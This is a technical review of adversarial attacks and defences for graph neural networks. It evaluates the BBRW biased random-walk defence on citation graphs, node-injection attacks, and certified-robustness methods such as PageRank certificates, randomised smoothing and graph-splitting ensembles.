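*Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (2024) tests a diffusion-based design, which also modifies the matrix used for message passing, against both Metattack and adaptive attacks. The baselines in the adaptive tests include GNNGuard and Soft Median. However, the adaptive results come from only one run, compared with 100 for Metattack.

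## What the tests of the biased random walk show

Hou and colleagues tested BBRW mainly with the restricted attack that had defeated the one-way walk. The attacker knows the trained model and can change any link except the target's own out-links. On Cora-ML, BBRW kept accuracy high under this attack, but on Citeseer two of the three models with BBRW were much less accurate than an MLP. The results also depend heavily on the restriction, because a false out-link at the target can do more damage to BBRW than to an undirected model.

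### Twenty targets per split

As in the earlier comparisons, Hou and colleagues used PGD to attack 20 random targets in each of ten random splits, and set the attack budget as a share of each target's links. Each split used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

With 20 targets, one extra mistake changes a split's score by five points. A model that is right 75% of the time would vary by about ten points from split to split through chance alone, and most of the standard deviations in the paper are between 5 and 10 points. The average over ten splits is uncertain by only two or three points, so chance could explain a lead of three points but not one of 20.

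The targets were also easier to classify than the average test paper on Cora-ML and harder on Citeseer, which widens the gap between the two graphs in the results below. On the clean Cora-ML graph, GCN classified 89.5% of the targets correctly, compared with 81.8% of all test papers. On clean Citeseer, it classified 59.0% of the targets correctly, compared with 66.2% of all test papers.

Neither version of the paper says how the researchers chose β. They tried 11 values from 0 to 1, but accuracy on the clean graph is unlikely to have determined their choice, since it barely changes between 0.2 and 0.8. One experiment in the 2023 version lists a "best β" beside each accuracy under attack, which suggests that they picked the value that did best under attack. If they used the same targets to choose β and to report the results, the scores are too high. Given the noise, the excess is probably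 a few points at most, far less than the main gains. Choosing β is a bigger problem in practice, because a defender has to do it before knowing the attacker's budget or which links the attacker controls.

### Cora-ML and Citeseer under adaptive attack

The table gives accuracy on the targets in per cent. The first number in each cell is for the base model and the second is for the same model with BBRW.

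| Graph and base model | Clean | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, MLP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 89.5 / 90.0 | 66.0 / 89.0 | 40.5 / 85.0 | 12.0 / 75.0 |
| Cora-ML, APPNP | 90.5 / 91.0 | 80.5 / 87.5 | 66.0 / 83.0 | 43.5 / 69.0 |
| Cora-ML, Soft Median | 91.5 / 92.0 | 83.0 / 92.0 | 73.0 / 88.0 | 47.5 / 84.5 |
| Citeseer, MLP | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 59.0 / 61.5 | 36.5 / 43.0 | 10.5 / 27.0 | 4.5 / 20.5 |
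| Citeseer, APPNP | 72.0 / 69.0 | 51.0 / 59.0 | 13.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 14.5 |
| Citeseer, Soft Median | 61.5 / 59.5 | 56.0 / 58.5 | 35.0 / 48.0 | 26.0 / 48.0 |

On Cora-ML, BBRW gives the best results of any defence covered so far under this attack. At the 100% budget, where the attacker can change as many links as the target has, BBRW raises GCN's score from 12.0% to 75.0%, about level with the MLP. No defence without BBRW scores above 50.0%. BBRW with Soft Median scores 11 points above the MLP, so the graph remains useful even at this budget.

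On Citeseer, GCN with BBRW scores below the MLP at all three budgets. APPNP with BBRW beats the MLP by ten points at the 25% budget but falls far below it at 50%. At 50%, GCN with BBRW (27.0%) also scores below GRAND (42.5%), RUNG (37.0%) and plain Soft Median (35.0%), none of which use link direction. Hou and colleagues write that most BBRW variants outperform the MLP. Under adaptive attack at these budgets, that is true of eight of nine scores on Cora-ML and two of nine on Citeseer.

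Soft Median with BBRW is the exception on Citeseer. Its accuracy is about level with the MLP's at the two larger budgets and 10.5 points higher on the clean graph, so a defender loses almost no accuracy by using it instead of the MLP. When there is no attack, adding BBRW changed accuracy over all test papers by only −1.3 to +0.8 points across the three base models and two graphs.

Tests using only transfer attacks would have missed much of the failure on Citeseer. At the two larger budgets, APPNP with BBRW scored 55.0% and 43.5% under transfer attack, but 26.5% and 14.5% under adaptive attack.

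### Why Citeseer is harder

In a second experiment on Citeseer, Hou and colleagues attacked a GCN that uses BBRW with only indirect attacks, which do not change the target's own links. The model scored 60.0%, 46.0% and 35.0% at the three budgets, compared with 43.0%, 27.0% and 20.5% under the restricted attack. Hou and colleagues use the comparison to show that the restricted attack is stronger, as expected, because it also allows false in-links at the target.

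At the 25% budget, the indirect attack lowers accuracy by 1.5 points from its clean value, while the restricted attack lowers it by 18.5. Most of the loss therefore comes from in-links at the target, which BBRW is supposed to discount.

A likely reason is that papers in Citeseer have few out-links. In the versions of the graphs described at the start, each cites 1.7 others in the dataset on average, compared with 2.8 in Cora-ML. BBRW can't protect a target that has no out-links. A breakdown of the results by number of out-links would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

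### The results at small budgets

The 2026 revision also lists results for budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. For many models, these lie on a straight line between the clean score and the score at 25%, which is a reason to treat them with caution. On Cora-ML, for example, DiGCN's accuracy falls by exactly seven points at each step, from 85.0% to 78.0%, 71.0%, 64.0%, 57.0% and 50.0%. The standard deviations (7.4, 7.3, 7.1, 7.0, 6.8 and 6.7) also lie on a line, to within rounding. The figures for DGCN and for GCN with BBRW on Citeseer under transfer attack show the same pattern.

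The figures, including GNNGuard's puzzling 77.0% at a budget of 5%, look like interpolations, although the paper presents them as test results. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to give such regular results.

The revision also reports oddly similar results for four rival defences, GARNET, HANG, NoisyGNN and RUNG. At the 100% budget on Cora-ML, each scores exactly 2.0 points lower under adaptive attack than under transfer attack, while the difference for the other undirected defences ranges from 1 to 47 points. GARNET simplifies the graph before training, HANG updates representations with equations from physics, NoisyGNN adds random noise inside the network, and RUNG uses yet another method. It is hard to see why such different designs would lose the same amount, so their adaptive scores are weak evidence of how BBRW compares with them.

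BBRW's own scores at 25%, 50% and 100% were already in the 2023 version, and they show neither pattern.

### How accuracy varies with β

Under transfer attack on Cora-ML, GCN with BBRW becomes more accurate as β rises, so testing only with transfer attacks would make the one-way walk (β = 1) look best. Under adaptive attack, accuracy peaks at about β = 0.8 and then drops, most steeply at the larger budgets. At the 100% budget, accuracy is 0% at β = 0 and 10.5% at β = 1, compared with 75.0% for the tuned model.

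The drop to the right of the peak happens entirely between β values of about 0.8 and 1, while the climb on the left spans a much wider range. A defender who is unsure about β should therefore probably choose a value slightly too low rather than slightly too high, at least against an attacker who can reach the neighbours' out-links.

Hou and colleagues also examined which links the adaptive attack changed. Against Soft Median with BBRW at β = 0.7, about 72% of the changes were to the target's in-links, even though each of these has less than half the weight of an out-link. About 14% were to the out-links of the target's neighbours, and another 14% were elsewhere. Against the one-way walk, about two thirds of the changes were to the neighbours' out-links. BBRW thus makes the attacker use most of the budget on links with little weight, unless PGD failed to find a better combination.

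### What the restriction rules out

Hou and colleagues call their attack weaker than the usual one but more realistic, because changing a user's out-links usually requires breaking into the user's account, which security systems may detect.

Indirect attacks also require more knowledge. When Zügner and colleagues limited how much an attacker could see, direct attacks on a GCN still did significant damage with 10% of the graph visible, while indirect attacks needed 75%. A defence that pushes attackers towards indirect attacks therefore means they need to see more of the graph, a difficulty that a budget doesn't measure.

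However, the restriction also rules out false out-links from the target, the attack that BBRW is least able to resist. Suppose the target has two genuine out-links and two genuine in-links, all connecting it with nodes of value 1, and the attacker adds two links connecting it with nodes of value −1. A plain average falls to 0.33. With BBRW at β = 0.7, the target's value falls to 0.54 if the false links are in-links, but to 0.18 if they are out-links. When β is above 0.5, a false out-link always does at least as much damage to this weighted average as to a plain one.

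The 2023 version tests an attacker that can change some of the target's out-links. The "masking rate" is the share of out-links that remain protected, and the budget is 50% of the target's links. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora-ML under adaptive attack.

| Masking rate | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Median | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
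| Soft Median with BBRW | 86.5 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

The gain from BBRW falls only from 16 to 13.5 points when half of the out-links lose their protection. The revision also tests masking rates down to 0% and still reports a clear improvement.

These results are better than the formula implies. If half of all possible out-links were open, the attacker could add a citation from the target to any of more than a thousand papers. BBRW should then do no better than an undirected model, and worse for many targets. Perhaps the masking rate has a narrower meaning, such as a limit on how much of the budget can go to out-links. Or PGD may have missed an effective attack, in which case BBRW's other adaptive scores may also be too high. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

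An attacker may also be able to get a false out-link without breaking into an account. In *Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker controls one node in a directed network and adds fake nodes around it to make a link-prediction model suggest a link from a chosen victim to the attacker. The attack assumes full knowledge of the model, but it also transfers to models the attacker hasn't seen. The victim still has to accept the suggestion, though many people on social networks do.

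### Global attacks

The restriction is broader in the global tests, where it protects the out-links of every test node. Since 80% of the nodes are test nodes, the attacker can change the out-links of only the other 20%. Most of the nodes a target links to are therefore protected too, which largely blocks the indirect attack that defeated the one-way walk.

GCN with BBRW did much better than plain GCN in these tests, especially at larger budgets. But these tests are easier for BBRW than the local ones, and they provide little evidence of how it would perform against a global attacker who can change out-links throughout the graph.

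### The strength of the attacks

Besides PGD, Hou and colleagues ran two greedy attacks, Nettack and the fast gradient attack (FGA), on the models with BBRW. FGA repeatedly changes the link with the most promising gradient. Each cell below gives accuracy on Cora-ML in per cent, first at a budget of 50% and then at 100%.

| Attack | GCN with BBRW | APPNP with BBRW | Soft Median with BBRW |
|---|---|---|---|
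| FGA | 84.5 / 77.0 | 85.0 / 77.0 | 91.5 / 92.0 |
| Nettack | 88.0 / 85.5 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 89.0 / 86.5 |
| PGD | 85.0 / 75.0 | 83.0 / 69.0 | 88.0 / 84.5 |

PGD reduced accuracy the most in five of the six comparisons. FGA had no visible effect on Soft Median with BBRW, whose accuracy was 92.0% with and without the attack. Similarly, a greedy attack was much weaker than PR-BCD in the earlier tests of plain Soft Median.

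PGD is a reasonable adaptive attack on GCN with BBRW. The BBRW matrix varies smoothly with the link weights, so no hard threshold blocks the gradient. PGD also found the indirect attack on the one-way walk, although it was not designed for that purpose. The high score of Soft Median with BBRW is less certain, because the attack has to find combinations of links that outweigh a robust average.

Mujkanovic and colleagues set a higher standard by designing a custom attack for each defence. The BBRW paper describes no attack designed for BBRW or any of its rivals. It doesn't name the loss used for PGD, although that choice can make a large difference. It also doesn't explain how Nettack, whose substitute model is undirected, was adapted to directed links. The printed version of PGD lacks the projection that keeps the changes within the budget during the search, but this may just be an omission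 from the text.

A brute-force search would be a useful addition, since it was often the strongest local attack in the re-test of seven defences. For a target with six neighbours on Cora-ML, trying every in-link at the target and every out-link at the neighbours requires testing about 20,000 changes per step, which is feasible for a small model. A gradient-free attack such as EvA could search for combinations of changes.

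Weak attacks on the rival defences can't explain BBRW's lead on Cora-ML, because they would make the rivals look better. But the whole comparison is made under a restriction that only a directed model can exploit. The researchers also didn't combine BBRW with GNNGuard or RUNG, so it is unclear whether Soft Median is the best defence to combine with it.

The tests also cover only evasion attacks. The 2023 version listed poisoning and global attacks as future work, and the revision added only global attacks. If the models were trained on the full clean graph, as is usual on these datasets, memorisation may have raised their scores.

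No independent test of BBRW seems to have appeared by December 2026, more than three years after the first version of the paper, so all the evidence for it comes from the group that designed it.

### Adding fake nodes

The restriction is easiest to justify when the attacker can only add new nodes. A fake account can't make existing users follow it, so all its links to real nodes are in-links, which BBRW discounts.

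Hou and colleagues tested this case with G-NIA, an attack from *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) that adds one malicious node. G-NIA trains a generator to produce the node's features and then its edges, using a substitute graph neural network to measure the damage. The trained generator can attack new targets without further optimisation. BBRW greatly reduced the effect of the injected links. Hou and colleagues don't say whether the generator was trained against BBRW or against an undirected substitute. If the substitute was undirected, this was a transfer attack.

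Some injection attacks assume links in both directions. In *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), the injected nodes' links to real nodes run both ways and can have fractional weights. The attack, PEA, queries the model once for its output on every node, collected in a matrix Z. It then computes the main eigenvector of ZZᵀ, which has one entry for each real node. PEA sets the negative entries to zero and uses the resulting values as link weights.

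The injected nodes have features of zero, so they do their damage as relays. For a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function, the change in the real nodes' outputs is

S_v S_vᵀ H,

where S_v holds the weights of the injected links and H holds the class scores computed from each node's own features. The product S_vᵀH collects a mixture of the real nodes' scores at each injected node, and S_v sends the mixtures back. This makes nodes of different classes look more alike.

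On Cora, adding 5% more nodes in this way lowered GCN's accuracy by 39 points, and adding 10% lowered it by 59. Random link weights were nearly as harmful, lowering the simplified GCN's accuracy by 33 and 56 points, compared with 42 and 59 for PEA. Most of the damage therefore comes from allowing many weighted links in both directions, rather than from how the weights are chosen.

How a model combines messages made a large difference. GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbours, lost 3 points when the attack added 5% more nodes. GIN, which normally sums over neighbours, lost 52 points with a sum and 5 with an average. BBRW also averages, so it may share some of this resilience whatever the value of β. However, GraphSAGE lost 55 points when Kohli and Sikdar gave the injected nodes one kind of random features instead of zeros.

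The main text of *PEANUT* reports no test of BBRW. If real nodes don't link back to injected ones, BBRW would give the step from a real node to an injected one a weight proportional to 1 − β, which should weaken the relay. If the links run both ways, as they could on a platform where many users automatically follow back, β makes no difference to them and BBRW has no advantage over an undirected average.

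Simpler defences can also stop this attack. In a citation or follower graph, a check that every link is either present or absent would reject fractional weights. This check can't be used in road-traffic forecasting, where models expect weighted links. Jaccard filtering also worked, because PEA links nodes without regard to their similarity. With a similarity threshold of 0.05 and 10% more nodes, the accuracy loss on Cora was only 4 points, although clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.5%.

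### What an out-link means in each graph

Hou and colleagues tested BBRW on seven other graphs and found that it made GCN more robust on all of them. They class PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and WikiCS as citation datasets, and use the other four, Amazon Photo, Amazon Computers, Flickr and Reddit, to test beyond citations. Whether these results support the case for trusting out-links depends on what a link records and who can create one.

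| Graph | What a link records | Who could add a false out-link |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, Citeseer, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv | One paper cites another | The paper's authors |
| WikiCS | One Wikipedia article links to another | Almost anyone who can edit the article |
| Amazon Photo, Amazon Computers | Customers often buy two products together | People who buy both products |
| Flickr | Two images share a property, such as a location or gallery | People who can give both images that property |
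| Reddit | The same user commented on two posts | Anyone who comments on both posts |

Only the citation graphs clearly fit the assumption that out-links are hard to fake. Even there, the restricted attack unrealistically lets the attacker rewrite the reference lists of the papers that the target cites. On Wikipedia, editing the target article to add a link is about as easy as editing another article to link to it, so there is little reason to trust one direction more than the other.

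The Flickr and Reddit links have no natural direction. If one user comments on two Reddit posts, each post is linked to the other in the same way. An Amazon link could have a direction if it recorded which product's page recommends the other, but not if it recorded only that the two products were bought together. The paper doesn't explain how directions were assigned in these four graphs.

If the test used versions of the graphs in which every link runs both ways, it would favour BBRW artificially. The adjacency matrix A would equal its transpose, so βA + (1 − β)Aᵀ would simply be A, and every genuine neighbour would have weight 1 whatever the value of β. The restricted attack, however, adds links in one direction only, so the attacker's links would be the only one-way links in the graph. At β = 0.8, each false in-link would have weight 0.2. A real attacker on Reddit would link two posts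 by commenting on both, which creates a link in both directions, and BBRW would give that link the same weight as any other.

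## What can be proved about random-walk propagation

All the evidence for BBRW so far comes from attacks, which only give an upper bound on its robustness. Certificates give a lower bound, and they also cover attacks not yet invented. If a model keeps 70% accuracy under the best known attack, and 50% of its predictions are both correct and certified, its true robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

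A certificate gives no information about budgets larger than the certified one, or about kinds of change it doesn't cover, such as new features. It also shows only that a prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can be certified too.

### Steering a random walker

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first certificate for graph neural networks against edge changes. It covers models whose output is linear in personalised PageRank, which is the share of time a random walker spends at each node if it keeps restarting from one given node. Their main example is π-PPNP, a close relative of APPNP. It turns the class scores H, computed from features alone, into final scores ΠH, where

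Π = α(I − (1 − α)D⁻¹A)⁻¹

and α is the restart probability. (The paper uses α for the probability of not restarting.) Since D⁻¹A follows only out-links, this is APPNP-RW, the one-way walk that failed in Hou and colleagues' tests, with infinitely many steps.

For a target t with class y and a rival class c, the margin is

Σⱼ Π(t, j) × (H(j, y) − H(j, c)), summed over all nodes j.

An attack on the trained model can only change how often the walker visits each node, not H, so the attacker tries to steer the walker towards nodes whose scores favour c.

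The attacker can switch some edges, called fragile edges, on or off, and the rest are fixed. A local budget limits the changes to each node's out-links, and a global budget limits the total number of changes. Fixing the target's out-links and making all other links fragile gives the restricted attack from the BBRW tests.

### Local budgets: an exact answer

When there are only local budgets, Bojchevski and Günnemann find the worst case exactly. They give the walker a reward at each node, equal to H(j, c) − H(j, y), and let the attacker choose each node's out-links to maximise the total. Their algorithm, policy iteration, works as follows:

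1. Start with any set of changes.
2. For each node, compute the reward that a walker starting there expects to collect before its next restart. Call this the node's value.
3. At each node, compare every possible neighbour's value with the average value of the current neighbours. Adding a link helps the attacker if the new neighbour is above that average, and removing one helps if the old neighbour is below it. Select the most helpful changes that the node's budget allows.
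4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stops changing.

A change that raises one node's value never lowers another's, so the same set of changes is the worst case for every target. One run per pair of classes is therefore enough to check the whole graph.

This attacker is strong because it can use the local budget at every node at once. Suppose the restart probability is 0.15, every genuine node contributes 1 to the margin and links to four other genuine nodes, and every hostile node contributes −1 and links only to hostile nodes. Adding one false out-link at the target alone lowers the target's margin from 1 to about 0.66. Adding one at every genuine node lowers it to −0.06, which flips the prediction. If the attacker cannot change the target's own out-links, the margin stays just positive, at 0.10.

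A higher restart probability also helps. At 0.3, the margin is still 0.36 when every genuine node, including the target, has one false out-link. In the paper's experiments, raising the restart probability made π-PPNP significantly more robust and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%.

### A global budget: only a bound

Real attackers have a limited total budget, and adding that limit makes the problem much harder. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that the limited problem is W[1]-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist even for small budgets. They therefore compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin. The prediction is certified if this bound is positive, but may or may not be vulnerable if it is negative.

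The bound comes from a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program can't count changed edges as whole numbers. Instead, a changed edge at node i costs

(how often the walker visits i) / (an upper limit on how often it could visit i).

In the linear program, changing an edge at a node that the walker visits half as often as it could counts as only half a change toward the attacker's limit. This attacker can therefore make more changes than the real one, so every certified node is robust, but the certificate may miss other robust nodes.

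### What the PageRank certificates showed

The experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer with 20 labelled papers per class. The local budget for a node with d links was d − 11 + s, or zero if that is negative, where s is the strength of the attack. At s = 10, the attacker can make d − 1 changes at each node. At s = 6, the attacker can make none at nodes with five links or fewer, which probably include most papers in Citeseer.

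Bojchevski and Günnemann also assumed that an attacker could not delete the edges of a spanning tree, a set of edges just large enough to connect every node. On Citeseer, this protected 2,109 of the 3,668 genuine edges, more than half.

Within these limits, they certified far more nodes against edge deletions alone than against deletions and insertions together. Nodes were most robust when most of the nodes within two steps belonged to one class, which fits the earlier finding that mixed neighbourhoods weakened Soft Median. π-PPNP was also more robust than label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges and ignores features.

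Bojchevski and Günnemann then trained π-PPNP to keep its worst-case margins large. On attacks that only delete edges, this training raised the share of certified nodes by up to about 13%, with the largest gain at the attack strength used in training. Accuracy on the clean graph did not fall, and on Citeseer the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the training loss. The exact method takes a few seconds for 10,000 fragile edges.

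When only local budgets apply, the test is exact, meaning that every node that fails it has an actual attack against it. Few other models allow this. GCN applies a nonlinear function between rounds of message passing, and Soft Median's weights depend on the representations, so neither is linear in PageRank. Policy iteration also requires that the attacker can choose the best changes at each node separately. This isn't possible in BBRW when β is between 0 and 1, because a new link from i to j changes the weights at both nodes.

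*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) presents RobLight, a solver that checks message-passing networks directly. It handles edge insertions and deletions for networks with up to four layers. The reported tests allow one to five changes in total.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the method behind Soft Medoid's certificates, works with any model because it needs only the model's predictions. It makes random copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each missing one with probability p₊, then takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on the copies. The random changes partly mask a few changes by an attacker, which limits how much the attacker can shift the vote shares.

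Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested such certificates on Cora-ML with p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0.001. With these values, if an attacker deletes one genuine edge, the share of copies containing it falls from 60% to almost zero. Suppose the right class had 80% of the votes before the attack. In the worst case, those votes came from all the copies with the edge (60%) and half of those without it (20%). After the attack, nearly every copy lacks the edge, so the right class gets only about half the votes. The certificate therefore requires an original vote share of more than 80%.

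For three deletions, only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the original copies lack all three edges, and the class can afford to lose only half of these. The required share rises quickly:

| Deleted edges | Vote share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 92.0% |
| 3 | 96.8% |
| 5 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The defender also has to estimate the true vote share, because it can classify only a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all agree, the defender can be 99% confident only that the true share is above about 99.5%, which is just enough for five deletions.

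### Why added edges are harder to certify

With the same settings, it is almost impossible to certify a prediction against even one added edge. A false edge appears by chance in 0.1% of the copies before the attack and in 60% afterwards. If the network misclassifies every copy that contains it, the correct vote drops from 99.9% to 40%. Certifying against a single insertion requires a vote share of about 99.92%, and establishing that share would take about 5,500 copies that all receive the same classification.

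Adding more random edges would hide a false one better, but it would obscure the genuine edges too. On Cora-ML, p₊ = 0.001 already gives each paper about 2.8 random neighbours, while p₋ = 0.4 leaves it 3.4 of its 5.7 genuine ones. With p₊ = 0.01, random neighbours would outnumber genuine ones by about eight to one.

The defender can instead delete more edges. At p₋ = 0.9, six false edges are all missing from 53% of the copies, so a vote share of about 94% is enough to certify robustness to six insertions. But each paper then keeps only 0.57 genuine neighbours on average, which leaves the network little information besides the paper's own features. The certificates for Soft Medoid fit this pattern, covering on average less than one added edge but more than five deleted ones.

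### BBRW with smoothing

Hou and colleagues applied Binghui Wang and colleagues' 2021 smoothing method to GCN with and without BBRW. GCN had higher certified accuracy with BBRW across the budgets they tested, and they describe the improvement as significant.

As with Soft Medoid, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original GCN with BBRW might still change its prediction after a single edge change. A defender who wants the guarantee has to use the vote as the prediction, which requires all the extra runs of the model.

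The result is also weak evidence for trusting out-links. A smoothing certificate depends only on the vote shares, so it takes no account of β or of which links are hard to fake. The test shows that BBRW makes GCN's predictions more stable when edges change at random. It isn't clear that β is the cause, since random changes should add about as many false out-links as false in-links. BBRW's different normalisation could partly explain the added stability.

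### Attacking the share of certified nodes

Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA, their gradient-free attack, to reduce the number of certified nodes instead of accuracy. They first worked out the vote share a node needs for its certificate. EvA then searched for edge changes that would push as many nodes as possible below that share. Drawing new random copies for every candidate would have been slow, so the attack reused the copies of the clean graph and redrew only the edges that each candidate changed.

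The attack targeted a network trained on attacked graphs, with certificates for up to three deletions on Cora-ML. Changing 5% of edges lowered its certified accuracy below the accuracy of an MLP but left the smoothed classifier's accuracy unchanged. By the calculation above, a node loses its certificate when its vote share falls below 96.8%, but its prediction stays correct as long as the right class has the most votes. A defender who checks only accuracy on some labelled nodes would therefore not notice the attack.

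The certificates are still valid. A certificate for the clean graph guarantees that deleting any three edges won't change the prediction. EvA changed far more than three edges, so the guarantee didn't apply, though most predictions still didn't change. The certificates that remain on the altered graph are also valid, but they cover small changes to the altered graph. The attack does make the certificates less useful, for example to a defender who sends every uncertified prediction to a human for checking.

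If someone altered the graph before the defender computed certificates, and the alteration caused a wrong prediction, a certificate can only show that the wrong prediction is stable.

### Larger budgets from splitting the graph

The largest certified budgets in recent work come from dividing the edges among many small graphs. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) assigns each edge to one of these graphs using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the edge's identity into a number. A network classifies the target in each graph, and the class with the most votes wins. Changing one edge affects only one small graph, so it changes at most one vote. If the leading class has 600 votes and the next has 150, changing up to 224 edges cannot alter the result, because each change narrows the 450-vote gap by at most two.

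Unlike guarantees from smoothing, this one involves no sampling error. Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% when an attacker may change 200 edges anywhere in the graph at test time. In a second version of the method, all the messages a node sends go into the same small graph, so a fake node affects only one vote, however many links it has.

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the idea to attacks made before training, by training a separate network on each part. Its method, PGNNCert, certifies some node-classification predictions against up to 25 changed edges. But an MLP is certified against any number of edge changes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the published code for *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* and found that PGNNCert's certified accuracy was below an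 MLP's on every graph they tried.

This happens because the parts contain too few edges. Tolerating more changes requires more parts, and with more than about 30, a plain ensemble of GCNs does worse than an MLP on Cora-ML. Gosch and colleagues deal with this by adding artificial edges. Within each part, a first network predicts every node's class. The method then links pairs of nodes that this network confidently places in the same class, and a second network trains on the resulting graph. Each part uses only its own share of the original edges, so a poisoned edge still affects only one vote.

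With 800 parts, the ensemble can certify a prediction against at most 400 changed edges, and its certified accuracy stays above the MLP's over a range of attack budgets on both Cora-ML and PubMed. This is the strongest certificate found against edge poisoning as of December 2026, but the margin over the MLP is modest. In one comparison, the ensemble's accuracy before any attack was about 76%, which is also the most it could certify, while MLPs scored between 68% and 74% on the four graphs in the study.

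Even this margin may depend little on the genuine edges. With 800 parts, each network receives only about ten of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges, and nearly all the others it trains on are artificial. A version with no genuine edges would be immune to every edge change, like an MLP, but could still benefit from the second round of training. Comparing the ensemble with that version would show how much the genuine edges contribute, which a comparison with Gosch and colleagues' plain MLP baseline does not.

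Bahi concludes in a 2026 survey that certified methods cover only restricted attacks and modest budgets. A budget of several hundred edges is more than modest for a graph of this size, but the method helps only when at least 60% of edges join nodes of the same class, and creating the artificial edges is too computationally demanding on graphs as large as ogbn-arxiv.

It is also unclear how far the certified figures lie below the true robustness. Gosch and colleagues found that an attack transferred from a GCN had little effect on the ensemble. An adaptive attack would have to account for how the edges are divided and how hundreds of networks are trained, and nobody has yet found a practical way to compute one.
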